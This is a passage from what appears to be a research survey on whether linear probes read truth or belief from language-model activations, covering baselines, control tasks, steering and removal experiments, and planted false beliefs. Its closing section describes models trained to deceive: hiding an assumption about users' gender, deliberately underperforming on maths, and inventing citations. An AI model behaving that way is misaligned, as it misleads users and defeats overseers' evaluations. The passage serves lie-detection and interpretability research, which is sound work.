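This check can weaken a claim considerably. Garg also examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The best of these probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier given only the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The model may still represent these attributes, but we can't tell from the scores because the conversations were role-plays written to reveal them.

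When a text classifier scores at chance, that rules out only the cues that such a classifier could learn from the training text. The probe could still be using something that the language model adds from its own training, such as the association between Paris and France, the probability of a sentence, or what most people believe. A stronger text classifier might also find cues that Garg's missed.

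### Arbitrary labels

Another concern is that a flexible probe might learn almost any set of labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this for probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

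| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on the meaningless task. The network's 97.3% on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. A similar control for truth would assign each country a random label and train a probe to predict that label from statements about cities.

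Researchers more often shuffle the labels among the training examples, as Azaria and Mitchell did. The probe's accuracy on the shuffled training data measures how well it can memorise, but its accuracy on new examples tells us much less, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which answer DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. It was 87.98% accurate after normal training and 28.24% after training on random labels. The paper concludes that the probe reads out information and does not perform extra computation. But a probe powerful enough to work out the answers itself would also fall to chance after training on random labels. Whether this probe does so matters because a plain linear probe reached only 31.85%.

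Control tasks with fixed labels for each word have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table from words to labels solves them almost perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the language model has random weights, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a linear probe could identify words more easily than it could read the real labels for two measures of sentence structure. This made selectivity negative for both measures, so low selectivity does not prove that the information is missing.

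The main limitation of shuffled-label controls for truth probes is that random labels are unrelated to truth or any of its confounds. A probe that tracks text probability would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, just as a probe that tracks truth would. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses both shuffled labels and a classifier trained on word features, since each checks something different.

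### Leaving a dataset out

Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on is a stronger check, because cues specific to the training data no longer help. But cues in the wording can still carry over to the new dataset. Garg trained text classifiers on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the user, then tested them on conversations from Llama-2-Chat. The classifiers identified three of the user attributes with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.90.

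The held-out dataset therefore needs its own text-classifier baseline. Garg trained text classifiers on the same statements as Marks and Tegmark's probes and tested them on the same new datasets. A classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, while the mass-mean probes scored 0.96 in the 13B model and 0.99 in the 70B model.

To put such scores on a common scale, Garg calculates

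U = (A − F) / (C − F)

where A is the probe's accuracy, F is the floor and C is the ceiling, the best accuracy possible with the full statement. The difference C − F is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because a statement and enough knowledge of the world together determine whether it is true. For the negated translations, this gives

13B: (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92

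70B: (0.99 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.98.

The floor's 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.55 puts U for the 13B result between 0.91 and 0.93, so the uncertainty in the floor hardly matters here. By contrast, a probe trained and tested on "larger than" that scored the same 0.96 would be below the floor of 0.99. The values of U are approximate because a true ceiling below 1 would raise them and a better text classifier would lower them.

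Two of the floors were far below chance. A classifier trained on "larger than" learns that a statement is true when the first number is greater. This rule is always wrong on "smaller than", so accuracy was 0.00. For probes trained on cities and tested on negated cities, the floor was 0.35. The tree-based classifier had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and the negated dataset repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed. A linear text classifier learned almost nothing from the cities data and stayed near chance at 0.47.

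Garg does not calculate U in these cases because, when a cue is reversed, the text classifier's accuracy no longer measures how much the wording can contribute. In the 70B model, a probe trained on "larger than" was 55% accurate on "smaller than", which is close to guessing. With a floor of zero, U would also be 0.55, which would misleadingly suggest that the probe had recovered about half of the headroom. Comparing the scores directly is more useful. The 13B probe's accuracy of 7% on the same test is close to the text classifier's 0%, so the probe may have learned the same rule. The 70B probe's 37% on negated cities is also close to the floor of 35%, but probably for a different reason. A mass-mean probe only compares two averages, so it is poorly suited to memorising individual pairs. The association between a city and its country is a more likely cause.

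Even a left-out dataset with a floor at chance cannot rule out a feature that matches truth in both datasets, such as wide acceptance.

### Unfamiliar wording

Garg's results make it unlikely that the transferring probes depend on wording alone. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that truth is nevertheless harder to read from activations when the wording is unfamiliar. They altered statements and question-answer pairs in five ways:

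| Change | Method |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random changes to characters |
| Punctuation noise | A stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| "Yoda" word order | Rearranged clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Negation | A negated sentence with the opposite label |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish |

To measure how unfamiliar the results were, they used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of a text:

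perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. As a check, Haller and colleagues counted how often the phrases occurred in the public training data of one model family, OLMo. Texts made of rarer phrases tended to have higher perplexity, and using the counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusions.

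On Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a neural network. Another measure used the probability of the model's answer when asked whether each statement was correct. It declined more steeply, with a slope of −0.64. For the neural network, the slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and −1.76 on MMLU exam questions. Restricting the test to exam questions the model normally answered correctly raised the AUROC but left the rate of decline about the same.

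Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade in every model they tested, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope, at −1.53, while Gemma-3 4B had a slope of only −0.07, and its slopes on all four datasets were within their margins of error of zero. The slopes are also hard to compare between models because they depend on both how far the AUROC fell and how much the perplexity rose. If garbled text raises perplexity less in a larger model, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope.

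Negating the statements did not reduce the probes' performance, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had failed on negated statements. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same version of the text, so the probes tested on negated statements had also been trained on them. Their result supports the view that the earlier failures came from how the probe was trained, not from missing information in the activations. Translation reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity cannot explain all of the decline. Translation errors may have contributed.

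These findings are compatible with Garg's. Garg found that wording alone is not enough to predict truth on most of the datasets, while Haller and colleagues found that the model often seems to need familiar wording to represent truth in a readable form. Both can hold because a probe can read a feature that the text alone does not reveal, even if the model computes that feature reliably only for clean, ordinary sentences. The negated translations all follow one short, cleanly written template, so a U of 0.98 on them is not evidence of a similar result on text with typos or unusual word order.

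Some of the decline may also come from the method. A few random typos in a short statement can corrupt the name that determines whether it is true. The researchers also chose the best layer for the original text and kept it for the altered versions, always reading the final token. If a model needs more layers to process garbled text, they could have missed information that appears in later layers. However, the model's direct answers also became less accurate, so the probe's position can't fully explain the decline.

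Passing a shuffled-label test does not rule out this problem. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) reports that probes for how models represent people's beliefs fell to chance accuracy with shuffled labels, as they should, but that changing the prompt without changing its meaning could still make the probes less accurate.

### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Typos can make it hard for the model to recognise a fact it knows. The model has no relevant knowledge about other statements. If the model asserts one of these and a probe classifies it as false, a researcher might conclude that the model lied when it was only guessing.

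In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and a claim that a drug called Alostat treats "candigemia". None of these things exist in reality or in published fiction, so a model should have no support for either the statements or their negations. They labeled these statements "neither" and combined them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

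They gave three existing kinds of probe, including the mass-mean probe and Bürger and colleagues' classifier, a way to abstain. The method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to decide which labels are plausible for a given score. A statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one label was plausible. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, so a confident classification doesn't establish that the model has any information about a statement.

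The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, combines three linear classifiers, each separating one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. It examines every token instead of only the last one. The older probes gave confident readings even at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim. sAwMIL outperformed them and transferred better to new subjects. Much of the gain seems to come from including "neither" statements in training, because a simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well on new subjects.

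Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. The directions of their "true" and "false" classifiers had a cosine similarity far from −1, the value for exact opposites. But training each classifier to separate one class from all the others can by itself produce this result. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), in equal numbers. A mass-mean probe for "true" points from the average of the false and invented statements, (−0.5, 1.5), to the true ones, so its direction is (1.5, −1.5). The same calculation for "false" gives (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are at right angles, although true and false statements are exact opposites on the first coordinate. The second coordinate might reflect nothing more than whether a name is unfamiliar.

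The invented names may be a dataset artifact for the same reason. A classifier could detect that "Staakess" is an unknown word without representing a lack of evidence about a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their examples need further validation and suggest using statements about events after a model's training data ends. Those statements could use only familiar names, which would remove the cue.

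### Controlled probes of belief

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The criteria are accuracy (the probe's readings track the truth), coherence (the readings fit together logically), uniformity (the readings work the same way across subjects) and use (the model uses what the probe reads). Mendozza and Søgaard applied what they call controlled probes both to ordinary activations and to the outputs of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

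Large models did well on accuracy and use. Probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were most encouraging for the attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results as support for the view that language models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies beliefs by the role they play.

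A probe that tracked popular opinion could also do well on accuracy, uniformity and coherence when tested on ordinary facts. Moderate coherence is hard to interpret too, because the probe may be misreading consistent beliefs or correctly reading inconsistent ones.

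## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

Of the four criteria that Mendozza and Søgaard tested, three (accuracy, coherence and uniformity) concern a probe's readings. The fourth, use, is whether the model draws on the information the probe extracts. A probe can extract information that no later step of the model's computation uses, and taking more readings can't reveal this. Researchers test use with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation during a run and check whether the model's output changes.

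### Decodable information and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann's example of an investor who reverses his uncle's bad share tips shows why it matters whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. When the uncle expects a share to rise, he buys it. The investor predicts that the share will fall, but this prediction doesn't explain why the uncle bought it. The investor reverses the tip himself, just as a probe computes its output with weights that lie outside the model.

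The reversed tips would even pass a simple test of coherence. If the uncle accepts a claim and rejects its negation, reversing both opinions means rejecting the claim and accepting its negation. But the reversed tips can contradict each other when one claim combines others. Suppose he thinks that share A will rise and share B won't, so he rejects the claim that both will rise. Reversing all three opinions gives the forecasts that A won't rise and that both A and B will.

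Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

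Harding illustrates the third condition with an example. Suppose BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense only if an activation can mark a noun as a verb and the rest of the model then processes that noun as a verb. Likewise, a model that holds a misconception should have activations that mark a false statement as true.

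A successful probe satisfies only the first condition. To test the second, Harding proposes reducing the information about the property while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information. This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers decode an activation. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the model's own way of decoding. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is also hard. In "The man with the children waves at us", the model may need to represent both which nouns are singular and how the sentence fits together. An intervention aimed at the first could damage the second, which would make the output worse even if the model weren't using the first.

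Not all philosophers accept all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a model's failures. *Use and usability* (2026) defends a version of the second condition for brains. If a scientist could decode information from one brain area, but that information is never available to other areas, it plays no part in producing behaviour and may not count as a representation.

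Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* applies similar reasoning to belief. They look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, where the model combines that tag with other information to produce its output. Use is one of their standards because beliefs guide action. Accuracy is another because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform well, so they require it only on subjects where a model should know the facts. All four standards come in degrees, so a representation can be more or less like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that belief does not in general require an internal tag, since people attributed beliefs to one another long before they could look inside a brain. They look inside language models because there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people, and a model's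 internals are much easier to access than a brain's.

### Moving activations from false to true

To test whether Llama-2 uses the direction a probe finds, Marks and Tegmark tried to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Their prompt contained two labelled examples, a wrong translation of "fruta" marked FALSE and a correct translation of "carne" marked TRUE. It then gave a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and the model completed the prompt with a label.

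While the model processed a new false statement, the researchers added a vector along a probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of the statement, where their patching experiment had found information that affected the answer. They set the vector's length so that, according to that probe, adding it would turn the average false statement in the training data into the average true one. For true statements, they subtracted the vector.

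To measure the result, let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". D_T is its average for true statements, D_F is its average for false statements, and an asterisk marks the value after the intervention. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

false to true: NIE = (D_F* − D_F) / (D_T − D_F)

true to false: NIE = (D_T* − D_T) / (D_F − D_T).

An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect. An NIE of 1 means the model labelled the altered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as real true ones, or altered true statements "FALSE" as confidently as real false ones.

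Suppose D_T is 0.6 and D_F is −0.4, a gap of 1. If the shift raises D_F to 0.37, the NIE is (0.37 + 0.4) / 1 = 0.77, and the model favours "TRUE" on the average false statement. An NIE of 0.13 would raise D_F only to −0.27, and the model would still favour "FALSE". The NIE measures the share of the gap that the shift closes, so it doesn't measure how many answers changed. If D_T were 0.1 and D_F were −0.9, an NIE of 0.77 would raise D_F only to −0.13, and the model would still favour "FALSE" on the average false statement.

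The table gives some of the results. The test statements were always Spanish translations, which none of these probes had seen in training.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
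| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can therefore control the model's answers about Spanish words. This is much stronger evidence than accurate classification alone that the model uses the direction, because changing information that the later layers don't use would not affect the answers.

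### Why equally accurate probes differ

The three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the logistic regression direction for cities had only a fraction of the mass-mean direction's effect. The earlier example with an unrelated feature helps explain how this can happen. In that example, truth affected only the first coordinate. The mass-mean direction was (2, 0), while logistic regression learned (1, −1) to cancel the unrelated feature.

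Marks and Tegmark scale each shift so that adding it raises the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For logistic regression, this is a rise of 2, which gives a shift of (1, −1). For the mass-mean probe, the shift is (2, 0). If the later layers read only the first coordinate, the mass-mean shift changes what they read by 2 and the logistic regression shift changes it by 1. If they subtract the second coordinate from the first, as the logistic regression probe does, both shifts change it by 2. The relative effects of the two shifts therefore depend on how the model reads its activations, which the probes' accuracy doesn't measure.

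The rule also makes the shift smaller as a probe's direction tilts further from the difference between the averages. The component of the shift along that difference is the full difference times the squared cosine of the tilt angle. This is half the difference at 45 degrees, as in the example, and a quarter at 60 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the direction found by logistic regression can tilt a long way without making the probe less accurate, so its weak effect may be partly due to a small shift.

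Shifting along the mass-mean direction also changes any confound the direction contains, so its stronger effect doesn't make it a purer measure of truth. In the cities data, one confound could be the association between a city and its country. Adding negated city statements should cancel that feature, but the effect in the 13B model rose, so the association is unlikely to be the main cause. In the 70B model, logistic regression was nearly as effective as the mass-mean probe for cities, and slightly more effective at shifting statements from true to false.

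### A control with no true or false statements

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that these directions represent truth. The mass-mean direction in that row comes from text that states no facts, yet in the 13B model it closed 70% of the gap from false to true and 54% from true to false. The mass-mean direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements closed 26% and 53%, although that probe was very accurate on the translations.

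Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction may work because truth and probability almost coincide on the Spanish translations, so the model may use probability to label them true or false. They still consider the result weaker than those for truth probes and list it among the questions they could not answer. It is weaker on average, but because the control reached an NIE of 0.70, the NIE of 0.77 for cities does not by itself show that the cities direction represents truth.

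The direction might also favour the word "TRUE" as an answer without encoding anything about the statement. Swapping the labels in the prompt, so that "FALSE" marks correct translations, would distinguish these possibilities. A shift along the direction should then make "FALSE" more likely if it makes the statement seem true, but "TRUE" more likely if it only favours the word. To separate truth from probability, the test would also need statements for which the two conflict, such as the negated translations.

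In newer work, Mendozza and Søgaard report that steering activations along their probes' directions reliably changed large models' behavior, and they count this as meeting the standard of use. This is good evidence that the models respond to those directions, but showing what the directions represent requires separate evidence.

### From one sentence to the next

A belief should also affect other beliefs. Someone who stops believing that New York is in the northern hemisphere should become less sure that its shortest day is in December. Schouten and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-2-13B, using the science questions from their study of premises. For premises labelled "correct", they moved the activations at the label and the full stop after it towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. They then measured how the probe's reading of the hypothesis changed.

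The readings fell for hypotheses that the premises supported and rose for those that the premises contradicted. If the model had only copied the shift from the premise to later tokens, the two sets of readings would not have moved in opposite directions, so it must have combined the altered premise with the relation between the sentences. A feature that only favours the answer "correct" would not explain the pattern well either.

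The largest change, though, was a fall of only about ten percentage points. In the smaller 7B model, changing the premise's label in the text had lowered the average reading of supported hypotheses about three times as much. Schouten and colleagues therefore describe the directions as only one of the causes of the model's judgement. The logistic regression direction again had a smaller effect than the mass-mean direction. All the shifts in this experiment had the same length, so a smaller shift cannot be the only reason its effect is weaker.

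Schouten and colleagues measured the outcome along the same direction they had used to move the premise, so their experiment connects one reading to another but doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed. Marks and Tegmark's intervention did change the answers, but it involved only one statement at a time. Together, the experiments make it likely that Llama-2 uses something closely related to truth, at least for simple material.

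### Removing the truth directions from a persona

Adding a vector along a direction tests whether the direction can change the output, while removing the direction tests whether the model needs it. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) applied the removal test to models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. When asked to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings on these falsehoods also moved towards "true", whereas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* system prompts had little effect on probe readings.

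Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the models' answers by between 0% and 13%. If the persona had changed the answers by changing what the models represented as true, the removal should have undone most of the effect. For example, if a model affirmed 60% of the falsehoods with the persona and 5% without it, reducing that 55-point effect by 13% would still leave it affirming about 53%.

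A truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at between 0.82 and 0.94, yet its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when a light form of fine-tuning changed the models. A probe's reading can therefore predict an answer very well even when its direction contributes little to that answer. This could happen if, for example, the persona affects the reading and the answer through separate mechanisms.

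Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect is real in these model families but less certain about the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes. Ghosh thinks the persona changes some other feature at the answer position. Such a feature must exist, because at the last layer the answer depends directly on the margin between the weights for the possible answers. The results suggest that the truth probes found a direction that correlates with this margin but has little influence on it.

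The activations may also contain the same information more than once. Suppose a model stores a statement's truth on two coordinates, each 1 for true and −1 for false, and answers according to the sign of their sum. A false statement lies at (−1, −1), with a sum of −2. Removing the first coordinate gives (0, −1), and the model still answers "false", although it was using both coordinates. Adding 2 to the first coordinate gives (1, −1), which raises the sum to 0, halfway to the value for a true statement. The same direction would therefore seem useless in a removal experiment but effective in a shifting experiment. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate on all their datasets, which suggests that such redundancy is realistic.

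The model could also get the information from elsewhere. When it writes its answer, it can draw on the tokens of the persona prompt and the statement, and later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed from earlier ones. Later layers also may not decode truth linearly, which is why Harding requires an intervention to reduce the information for all plausible ways of decoding it. Training a new probe on the altered activations is a partial check. If the new probe can still tell true statements from false ones, the removal was incomplete.

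### What each kind of result supports

If shifting an activation along a probe's direction changes the answer, the later layers respond to that direction, at least for the tokens, layers and kind of prompt tested. This doesn't establish that the direction represents truth, as the "likely" control shows. It also doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because a large shift can produce activations that no normal text would. The case for truth is stronger if the same shift changes several different outputs as a change of belief should, and does so better than shifts along directions for probability or association.

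If removing a direction leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not need that direction for that answer. It may have used a belief about the statement through a redundant direction or another token. Still, the result undermines the common use of probes to explain an answer by a reading that changed with it. In Ghosh's experiment, the readings changed with the persona, but that is not good evidence that the models gave the scholar's answers because they had come to represent those answers as true.

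Researchers could also use removal to test for lying. A model that always tells a rival the opposite of a secret bit, as in Jayabahu's game, has to use the bit to choose its false answer. If researchers removed all information about the bit, the model's answers to rivals should be right about half the time. A model that plays a scholar from 1500 may not need to know which claims are false, because it could recall what people wrote at the time. If it still gave its false answers after researchers removed all truth information, it probably was not using its knowledge of the truth to produce them.

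## The model's own belief and what is widely believed

Even if a model uses the direction a probe finds, that direction may represent what most people believe rather than what the model believes. Simple statements can't separate the two, because a competent model and most people both judge them correctly. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation in their own datasets.

### Statements that separate truth, belief and popularity

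Researchers can distinguish these notions by testing probes on common misconceptions, obscure truths, and false claims planted in the model by training. The table shows what a perfect probe for each notion would output.

| Statement | Probe of truth | Probe of the model's belief | Probe of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | true | true |
| Coughing can stop a heart attack. (The model rejects this.) | false | false | true |
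| Coughing can stop a heart attack. (The model accepts this.) | false | true | true |
| Olaus Rudbeck spoke Swedish. (The model knows this.) | true | true | false |
| A false claim that researchers planted | false | true, if the planting worked | false |

The coughing example comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), where GPT-3 answered that coughing can help. If a model rejects this misconception, the statement reveals a probe that tracks popularity but can't show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's belief. The same is true of obscure facts, such as which language the seventeenth-century Swedish scientist Rudbeck spoke. Historians know the answer, so this example also can't reveal a probe that tracks expert opinion. If the model shares a misconception, its belief differs from the truth but matches popular opinion. Of these examples, only the planted claim separates the model's belief from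 both truth and popularity.

Using misconceptions also requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, which removes any misconception the model shares. *The MASK Benchmark* uses a procedure that doesn't depend on the correct answer. It asks the model a neutral question three times, adds two questions about related details, and counts a belief as firmly held only if all the answers are consistent.

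Models' ordinary mistakes can also help test whether a probe reads truth or belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies probes trained on true and false statements to answers that models wrote themselves. The probes' readings did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. This is evidence that the probes read belief rather than truth, although a probe that read the model's confidence would also predict retractions.

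### False facts planted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they described a world in which it is true, including its background and consequences. Another language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For comparison, they also tried persuasive system prompts and a method that edits individual facts in the model's weights, which worked poorly.

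The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, models that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. The fine-tuned models also mostly kept to the claims when another model argued against them for four turns.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of the altered model, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true or false answers. They applied it to questions about the planted claim, answered once with the original fact and once with the claim. They counted the planting as successful only if the probe classified the claim as true and the original fact as false. The probe usually did so, except for the most implausible claims. A probe that tracked truth itself would not have changed its classifications, because the facts had not changed.

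The probe also classified most claims as true when a system prompt supplied them, although the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not genuinely believe the claims. If so, the probe misread their beliefs, perhaps because the planted answer was also the one the prompt called for. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, system prompts barely changed the probe readings, but those prompts described a character instead of arguing for a particular claim.

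In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Half of the planted claims were true, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim had been planted.

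| Type of false claim | Example | Claims that passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | all |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | none |
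| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | none |

Plausibility therefore matters a great deal. In the 70B model, the probability the unaltered model gave the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. But plausible claims are also a weaker test, because the model may have favoured them before any planting. The unaltered model often did so with the false claims about recent events, so the planting may have contributed little to a "true" reading on those.

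The claims that failed the stricter test are also hard to interpret, because a probe can detect a planted falsehood that the model believes. The planted documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe responded partly to how normal or hypothetical a statement seemed. Behaviour was also mixed for some of these claims. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

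Planted claims do not fully remove the popularity confound either. Few people think that Roman concrete absorbs methane, but the model was trained on thousands of documents that present this as established. It may have learned both the claim and that people accept it, in which case a probe that tracks the model's estimate of popular opinion would also classify the claim as true. Training on documents that present a claim as correct but rejected by most people would separate the model's own belief from its estimate of popular opinion.

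Repetition also makes the wording of a claim more probable. One of Slocum and colleagues' variations could be used to control for this. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt stated that the claim was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model's answers no longer reflected the claim. If a probe still classified the claim as true in such a model, that result would more likely reflect familiarity than belief.

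### Matched worlds and grafted beliefs

The documents that Kumar and colleagues wrote about AI users control for differences in subject and format. All four sets drew on the same 1,625 scenarios, and each document had a counterpart in every other set with the same task, genre and outline. Only the users' main motive differed: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals or simply finishing the task. Kumar and colleagues fitted the truth direction to the unaltered model and never refitted it, so planting the claims could not have influenced their choice of direction. Each altered model's preference for its own documents' claims is therefore better evidence that the model changed. However, the documents present each motive as an established finding, so the model's own belief still coincides with what it takes to be widely believed.

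The models' behaviour partly matched the readings. In one game, a model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. When the other player had a record of exploitation, models trained on the exploitative documents sent $0.08 if it was a person and $7.19 if it was a random device. But the models' actions sometimes differed from their expectations. After ten generous exchanges with an AI user, these models and the ones trained on helpful users expected similar returns ($14.90 and $15.20), but sent about $3.70 and $8.60 respectively. A probe reading of what a model expects would not have predicted the difference in the amounts sent.

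Planting one belief can also disturb others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic documents begin to treat unrelated invented things as real, which its authors call reality drift. They propose grafting as a remedy. Researchers usually fine-tune the finished chat model. In grafting, they fine-tune the raw model that preceded it and add the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the chat model:

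θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ = θ_raw + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_raw)

Here θ stands for a model's weights. The second form shows that this approximates planting the belief and then post-training the model, without repeating the post-training.

The researchers measured drift by how much more real a model considered actual things than made-up ones. They took one measure from the probabilities of the model's answers and another from truth probes. These are the gaps for Qwen3-14B, in percentage points, averaged over four planted behaviours:

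| Model | Gap in the model's answers | Gap in the probe's readings |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| Usual method | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| Grafted | 69.7 | 18.6 |

Grafting does better on both measures, but the measures differ on what changed. In the model's answers, made-up things came to seem more real. With the usual method, the probe's probability that made-up things were real rose only from 45% to 50%, while its probability for actual things fell from 76% to 60%. The 45% reading came before any planting, so the probe was imprecise from the start.

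A probe's "true" reading on a planted claim should therefore be compared with its readings on unrelated false claims. If those also move towards "true", the cause may be general damage to the model rather than a new belief in the planted claim. As one safeguard, Slocum and colleagues started each document with a tag, which the model did not learn to reproduce. In a test on Qwen3-14B, such a tag removed much of the drift towards "true" on unrelated false claims.

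### Models trained to deny their beliefs

To test lie detectors, researchers need models that believe one thing and say another. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Did you lie?* that many earlier test models may not qualify. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. In seven families of earlier models, the researchers found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their outputs lies.

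They therefore trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. One kind assumes every user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and a third invents citations about AI safety. Each discusses its secret in its chain of thought and then denies it in the answer.

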